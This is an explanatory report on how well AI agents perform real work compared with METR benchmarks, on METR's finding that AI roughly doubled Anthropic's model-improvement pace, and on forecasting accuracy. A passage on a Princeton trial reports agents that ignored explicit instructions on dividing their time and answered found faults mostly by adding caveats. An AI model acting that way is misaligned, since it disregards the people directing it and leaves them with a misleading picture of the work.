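Agents are getting better at real work as well as at tests, but the jobs they can handle in real work are much shorter than those on METR's benchmark. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, twice the share in March. On METR's tests, the best public models had a 50% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) of up to 27 hours. The two figures probably measure human time differently, which explains part of the gap. Even when an agent can do a job, employers may gain little until they change how people check and organise the work.

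### A trial in which AI slowed people down

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They had five years' experience on average, according to Fortune. Each developer listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to the blogger Dubach. Random assignment should have made the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so any large difference in average time should come from the AI.

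Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

A tool that often works can still cost time. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes c hours. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected time is

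c + (1 − p) × t

so the agent saves time only if c is less than p × t. For a three-hour task and a 46% success rate, the limit is about 83 minutes. Developers who know a project well have a low t, which leaves less room for checking. That may be part of the reason why AI slowed this group down.

The trial was small, and it tested early-2025 tools with developers who already knew their projects. Its finding about self-assessment remains more relevant, because many later claims about productivity rest on asking people how much time AI saves them, and these developers were wrong even about whether it saved them time.

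### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

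METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 60% of the time on 30 of them and 5% on the rest. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, METR will measure 5%.

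Other problems arose after the tasks were allocated. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slower tasks, work without AI would have looked faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while waiting, also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR called its new data very weak evidence on the size of the speed-up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes slightly further, saying that the results suggest "material acceleration" from newer models. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is consistent with this, but it can't replace a measurement, since the first group also believed that AI was helping.

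METR could pay more for shorter and stricter experiments, or give everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment. Doing so would stop people from choosing their tasks to suit the trial, but the developers keenest to use AI would be even less willing to join.

### What happens to tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe far more work than METR can pay for. In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for the tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents. It used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, so tasks with a clear result are probably overrepresented.

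A person intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. These successes are little evidence that the agents can work autonomously, although a researcher who saves six hours of work with ten minutes of corrections still benefits.

In November OpenAI followed up with the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

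Staff choose which tasks to delegate, so the rise may partly reflect a change in those tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself gave this warning. Researchers may have learned which jobs to keep away from agents, which would inflate the October figures. But OpenAI also found that they were delegating longer and higher-level work than before, which would lower the figures.

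### Naam's case against the graphs

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used these data to argue that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

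Naam compared these lengths with the time horizons predicted by the models' ECI scores. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five extra ECI points. By this rule, the expected horizon was roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, or 33 and 41 times the real-work horizon. On his account, the gap is widening, since OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, would predict.

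The expected horizons are extrapolations. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure, so much of the 33-fold gap comes from the rule that converts ECI points into hours.

### Would an insider need as long?

METR's human testers were new to the projects, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be as much as ten times faster than they were. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of OpenAI's researchers would take, ten hours on METR's scale could be one hour on OpenAI's. Naam's 33-fold gap would then shrink to 3.3-fold, or less than two doublings. However, ten is the top of the range, and the right factor may be much lower.

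The chosen success rate matters just as much. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

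The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the October figure, close to the largest difference one would expect between an insider and a newcomer. The 80% horizon hardly changed. So Naam's argument is strong if employers need agents to succeed four times out of five, and much weaker if half the time is enough.

The implied 80% figures are fragile because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have risen to 36 minutes. A worse result should not give a longer horizon, and it does so here only because the curve becomes steeper. Naam used OpenAI's month-by-month series, which is a better basis, but his comparison of growth rates covers only four months. At METR's pace,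 horizons would have grown 2.2-fold in that time, and a shift in the mix of tasks could easily hide a change of that size.

Real-work data also tend to understate the 80% horizon in ways that benchmarks don't. When the classifier misjudges how long tasks take, some easy jobs end up in the long group and some hard ones in the short group. This flattens the curve, making success seem to depend less on length than it does. Impossible requests also lower the measured horizon. If one task in ten can't be done, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as October's, that cuts the 80% horizon to about a third of what it would otherwise be. Naam adjusted for bad requests, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how many there were.

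Some of these problems are part of the job, though. Employees regularly deal with vague requests and broken tools, and good employees ask what the request means or repair the tool. A benchmark that removes such obstacles measures real skills but leaves out one that employers pay for. Naam accepts that METR understands this gap, and he mainly criticizes forecasts that ignore it.

### Which success rate matters?

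In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and unreliability the key problem with generative AI. He points out that models that have nearly exhausted METR's tasks at 50% still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%.

The right success rate to require depends on how much harm a failure does, as comparing coding agents with self-driving cars shows. By the formula above, an agent that succeeds half the time on three-hour tasks saves an average of 80 minutes per task if instructing and checking take ten minutes, but nothing if they take 90. Naam's 80% is a reasonable middle value, but a 16-minute horizon at that rate doesn't mean agents are useless for longer jobs.

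Google's examples of its own staff's work fit this picture. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*, agents are helping Google move programs of more than 800,000 lines from the languages C and C++ to Rust. The old program provides an exact standard for the new one, so tests can catch many of the errors and the agent can try again. This helps explain how a system that is reliable only up to nine minutes can contribute to such a large project. The examples are also successes that Google chose to publicise, without a count of failures.

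### Grading the finished product

Completed work often has to satisfy a client or an editor, whose standards are hard to put into a test. For example, a March 2026 note linked from METR's report found that many solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the projects they were written for. A solution can fix the bug and still be badly written or hard to maintain.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a harder trial. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the main research questions from two then unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to produce papers of their own. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

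The researchers spent over 100 hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and then never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent. METR's tasks would rarely reveal that last weakness, because few of them require careful use of a limited resource, as Witkin notes.

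Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and after months of working on the same question they may have preferred their own approach. No human team attempted the same questions in six days, so the trial doesn't show how many people would have passed. Its detailed account of the failures is more useful than the score of zero out of two. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own work.

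Scores are much higher on tests that cover several professions. Business Today reports that Gemini 4 Argon leads an evaluation of tax, legal, coding and finance work with 68.9%. Such a percentage can be an average mark or the share of jobs done correctly. A tax return that earns 69% of the marks may be unusable, but an agent that gets 69% of returns completely right could save an accountant a lot of time.

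### What customers pay

Todd favours revenue as a measure because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold.

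Customers pay this money for AI, so it is directly tied to AI use, but it is less closely tied to useful output. A company may buy AI to experiment, or because its rivals have, and the developers in METR's first trial would presumably have paid for tools that slowed them down. Repeat purchases are better evidence of useful output, because a firm has had time to notice whether its costs have fallen, but total revenue doesn't separate them from first purchases.

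OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These researchers know the tools better than almost anyone, but the trade was hypothetical, and people can misjudge their own productivity.

### Why employers may gain less than their staff expect

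Dubach cites a survey of 121,000 developers in which 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month. Getting an organisation to finish more work is harder than getting developers to use AI, because of several obstacles that better test scores don't automatically remove.

Small error rates add up. If a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole job right only about 60% of the time. A person can check every step, but checking takes up much of the time the agent saved.

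An agent also lacks much of what staff know. An experienced employee remembers why the firm stopped using a supplier and which manager has to approve an exception, and often nobody has written these things down. Lee points out that at work it may not even be clear what task needs doing. An agent can ask, or staff can write this down for it, but both take time.

Someone also has to answer for mistakes. For example, an accountant who signs a company's accounts is responsible for them no matter who prepared the figures. As long as this is the case, the accountant has reason to check an agent's work, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than a junior colleague.

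Finally, when one stage of a job speeds up, the other stages limit the total gain. Suppose a planning office spends 40% of its time on each application drafting reports and 60% on site visits, consultation and approval. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, the total time falls by only 36%. To gain more, the office must change the other stages, which may require new rules as well as new software. OpenAI likewise expects people in its own research to spend a growing share of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate.

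### Do adaptable systems need less reorganisation?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones, and they call for institutional reform. On this view, even a sharp rise in test scores could take years to change how a hospital or a ministry works.

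The best argument that AI will spread faster than past technology is that past technology spread slowly because it could not adapt. A firm that bought accounting software in the 1990s had to put its records into the program's format and train its staff to use the program. An agent that learns a job from a manual and a few corrections can use the firm's existing forms and take instructions in plain language, so the firm could bring it in much as it brings in a new employee. Adaptability would then speed up adoption as well as widen what AI can do.

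Programmers' behaviour gives the reply some support. Within months, many developers in METR's second trial had become unwilling to do half their work without AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. But these are about the easiest cases one could choose, because programmers pick many of their own tools and can undo most mistakes, and OpenAI's researchers don't pay list prices.

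Current agents are also less adaptable than the reply implies. In Epoch AI's board game, the best agents had only recently begun to improve with practice. In the Princeton trial, agents ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time, a failing that would call for close supervision in a new employee.

Better learning would remove some obstacles faster than others. An agent that remembered corrections would learn a firm's unwritten knowledge and make fewer errors as it did. Legal responsibility would change more slowly, because courts, regulators and insurers would want a record of safe use before letting firms drop human checks. New firms may shorten the delay by designing their work around agents from the start, but they still need customers and, in medicine or law, a licence. If systems become much more adaptable, their effects will probably spread quickly through software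 and unregulated office work, while Kapoor and colleagues' slower timetable remains the better guide for hospitals and government.

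## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's records in 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because its staff now use AI in their research. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version of the assessment, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The doubling doesn't mean that progress will keep getting faster, because improvements become harder to find.

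### How the loop works

AI can speed up its own development in three steps:

1. Researchers use their company's best model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas.
2. They test more ideas in the same time, so they finish the next model sooner.
3. The next model takes over more of the work, so the one after it may arrive sooner still.

In the extreme case, AI would design and build its successors without human help, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* calls recursive self-improvement. AI can start speeding up its own development long before that, while people still direct the research.

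Whether the loop accelerates depends on two numbers. Suppose that each new model makes research s times as fast as the previous model did. Suppose also that each improvement of a given size takes h times as much work as the last, because researchers tend to find the easiest ones first. Then

time to the next model = time to the last model × h ÷ s

A larger h means that returns to research effort diminish faster. The loop accelerates if s is greater than h and fades if s is smaller. If they are equal, models keep arriving at the same pace however much AI contributes.

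Here are two invented cases in which the first model takes 12 months. The last column repeats the fading case without help from AI.

| Model | Accelerating: s = 1.5, h = 1.25 | Fading: s = 1.25, h = 1.5 | No AI help: h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Third | 8.3 | 17.3 | 27 |
| Fourth | 6.9 | 20.7 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 5.8 | 24.9 | 60.8 |

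In the accelerating case, the formula gives an unlimited number of models within 72 months. That is impossible, so s would have to fall or h would have to rise before then. In the fading case, AI cuts the time to the fifth model from 158 months to 89, even though each model takes longer than the last. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without setting off an accelerating loop.

Some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. For that to happen, s would have to stay above h for several generations. Nobody can measure either number directly, but a company's records can show whether its AI models are improving faster than before.

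### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, headcount and AI use, and estimates of how efficient Anthropic's methods had become. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data, and METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

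METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR combined this with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

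Unreleased models strengthen the case. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. Three of these newer models finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos as the explanation for the scores, although the public models alone would not.

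The 1.5-to-2.8 interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The choice of assumption matters because recent models score near the top of many tests. A small gain there represents a lot of progress if the last few tasks on a test are much harder than the rest, but little if they are only slightly harder.

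### Could something else explain the acceleration?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more computation every year, but steady growth in computation can explain only a steady pace of improvement.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. He points out that Mythos came from a training run that used much more computation, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4-fold. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. That may be true, but readers cannot judge how much the unpublished evidence adds. METR's better public answer is that the models after Mythos make a lasting change look more likely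 than a single jump.

METR could not rule out new staff, methods and data as firmly. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This argument is weaker for hiring than for a single breakthrough, because a company can keep adding staff. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and admits it may still be underestimating them.

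When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4-fold. To use invented numbers, suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 8 points a year, the whole industry gained 11, and Anthropic now gains 15.2. Its pace is 1.9 times its own past rate but only 1.4 times the industry's. Anthropic may have been slow before and then caught up, or rivals may have trained their models more closely for benchmarks, which would make the industry's past progress look faster than it was. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but found it convincing.

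The least settled explanation is still that benchmarks favour trained skills. Anthropic's index relies on tasks that software or a language model can grade, and these are the easiest tasks to train for. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration for this reason. But the index can also miss real progress. METR notes that scores in mathematics are not improving much faster than before, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

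### What the 80% estimate means

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). At the same 80% share, AI's speedup would be about 1.2-fold if the overall acceleration is 1.3-fold, and about 2.1-fold if it is threefold.

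The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. Rodriguez cites the timing as evidence, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR attributes much of the acceleration in those first months to other causes, which weakens this evidence. The interviews provide more direct evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

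### How can staff be 12 times as productive if progress has only doubled?

In October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They responded with emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, and METR treated their estimates as very weak evidence.

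Even an accurate 12 would be compatible with a doubling of progress, because AI doesn't speed up every part of the work. Suppose that AI makes 55% of the work on a new model 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The whole job then takes

0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 = 0.496

of the original time, so it gets done about twice as fast.

People may also use AI for work that they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make charts in one hour that would have taken 12 hours by hand. She worked 12 times as fast, but if the charts were worth only an hour of her time, she gained nothing. METR (2026) gives this as a reason why measures of speed probably overstate the value of AI. METR's *Featured Research* reports a survey that instead asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR doubts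 that the gains were that large.

Discoveries also don't increase in proportion to research effort. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in computation and half from research. If computation kept growing as before, research would have to produce three times as much progress to double the total pace. Staff who were 12 times as productive could achieve that even if each unit of effort yielded only a quarter as much progress as before.

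None of this establishes that 12 is accurate. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. It proposed surveying employees who understood exactly what the different measures of productivity meant, even if that made the sample less representative.

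### Can code output settle it?

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged into its software. They merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued that if a line of code was worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that researchers' total output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree.

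In a common model of this kind,

research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is the share of a researcher's time that goes into coding. If a is one third and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is only fourfold and output rises about 1.6-fold.

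A comment on Kwa's argument considers what happens if code and other work have to grow together. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs the same amount of code, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code must mean that researchers now produce much more code per project. The extra code may allow more thorough experiments, or much of it may be of little use.

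### The missing evidence

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything not already public, and let METR say that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in its methods, key intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Even with the full data, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

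Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

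The argument about a roadmap is plausible for details of which uses of AI had paid off, since a rival would learn a lot from them, but it applies less well to the size of the acceleration. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than twofold, while METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR says the public report understated the acceleration overall. Twofold matters because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market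 listing that it has crossed this threshold.

METR is largely but not fully independent. It takes no payment from Anthropic but got free use of the company's models. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises redactions.

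In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research. The November findings support this second criticism, since people still direct the research and AI mostly assists them. By then METR also had much better evidence, because it could follow internal measurements over time instead of relying on staff opinion, although the public saw much less of that improvement.

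### Chips for experiments

Faster coding stops helping once a company runs out of computing power to test what its staff have written. Suppose researchers can set up 50 experiments a month and the company has enough chips to run 100. If AI lets them set up 12 times as many, they will have 600 experiments ready but can still run only 100. The pace of research at most doubles, and faster coding won't help further until the company gets more chips or designs experiments that need less computing power.

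A company short of chips can run smaller experiments, but it could then miss ideas that, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale. AI can ease the shortage by finding ways to use chips more efficiently or predicting which experiments are worth running. Leading companies are also still adding computing power quickly, though they can't keep up the present pace for many years.

METR saw no evidence that a lack of data, better methods, or computation for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It did not have much confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the details, so outsiders can't tell how close any of these limits might be.

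### Choosing what to work on

Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth the effort, and AI is weaker at this than at writing code. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions. Anthropic's figures suggest rapid change. Early in the year, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

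Trying many ideas can partly make up for poor judgment. One Anthropic researcher said the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This works when an experiment is small and gives a clear result. It is much less useful for deciding how to spend a training budget that allows only one or two full-scale runs, or for choosing a direction whose value won't be clear for months. The agents in the Princeton trial had similar trouble and soon dropped some promising directions.

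If people must keep making these decisions, their time will eventually limit how fast the loop can run. In the earlier example, AI sped up 55% of the work. Even if it did that part instantly, the other 45% would limit the overall speedup to about 2.2-fold. A much larger speedup would require AI to take over some of the remaining work, so better research judgment could matter more than another large gain in coding speed.

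### Are improvements getting harder to find?

METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because it expected diminishing returns and the need for computation to limit the pace of progress unless some other input grew a great deal. AI's contribution to research may be that input. If each new improvement takes more work than the last, that contribution would have to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

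METR did not observe strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. This is encouraging for the company, but the observations cover a short period. A new source of research effort may first use up easy improvements that nobody previously had time to try, such as ideas that researchers skipped because they took a day or two to implement. Once staff have worked through these improvements, h could rise.

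METR's 1.9-fold estimate compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so it can't show whether progress is accelerating in a loop or rose once to a faster but steady pace. METR does report signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. Staff also say their productivity doubled within months, although the polls are poor evidence. However, Epoch AI's public index showed no clear second acceleration up to September 2026, though it could not include the unreleased models that METR's case partly depends on.

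Anthropic's progress over the next year would be a better test. If AI keeps taking over more of the research but the index rises no faster than in 2026, s and h are probably about equal. If the index speeds up again without extra growth in computation or staff, the case for an accelerating loop will be much stronger. A slower rise would be harder to interpret, because companies may choose to hold back. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, while METR was still carrying out the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its capability work.

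## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The founders of AI research expected human-level machines decades too early. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue would rise, and nearly all have underestimated progress in mathematics. Company leaders have still tended to predict advances too early, though by much less than the founders did. Forecasts of everyday abilities and social effects have a mixed record.

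### Always 20 years away?

In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both had seen programs prove theorems and play draughts, and they thought these narrow successes covered much of the distance to general ability. Neither had a way to measure how much progress was still needed, so little could show they were wrong before their deadlines passed.

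*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a historical tendency to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, and leaves open whether AI researchers still do this. Their median date was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in a 2023 survey, which was 24 years away. If researchers always predicted AGI in 20 years, their date would move one year later every year, but it moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

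The record of such forecasts is also bound to look bad, because Simon's has already failed, while nobody can score a forecast for 2047 until that year unless AGI arrives sooner.

### Benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics). Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI did better than expected on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given these four results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result only 2.3%.

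If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring. But better language models produced all four, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't slow to believe in new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

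A group that followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
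| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

Forecasters' largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, partly because many of them expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. His main example is the math benchmark FrontierMath, and the original forecasts support it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the panel's first round, in summer 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 31% at the end of 2025, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. The public's median predictions were 27%, 38% and 50%. By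 Todd's figures, AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The typical expert had given only a one-in-four chance that the score would pass 93% by the end of 2030.

Todd says his 32% forecast was for the end of 2026, but the LEAP question did not cover that year. He probably meant 2025, in which case his forecast was close to the median expert's.

His claim about time horizons also needs a small correction. He writes that most people expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI reached it in April. Three hours was the public's median forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, while METR's figure of 8 May was 3.1 hours. AI had not yet passed the experts' forecast, but it had made more than four fifths of the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours with over seven months left.

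### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third among the 421 forecasters, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The record was then about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she went higher because growth seemed to have sped up.

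METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. She knew the 12-hour figure was noisy, but Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and agents elsewhere had built whole programs that would take a person weeks.

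So far, Cotra's original forecast looks more accurate than her revised one. METR's November figure for public models, from a different set of tasks, was up to 27 hours, close to her original median. She may have revised her forecast too much in response to one uncertain measurement, so raising every estimate won't necessarily make forecasts more accurate.

### Practical abilities

Forecasters were most wrong about original mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The 2023 survey had put the date at 2050. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important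 open problems.

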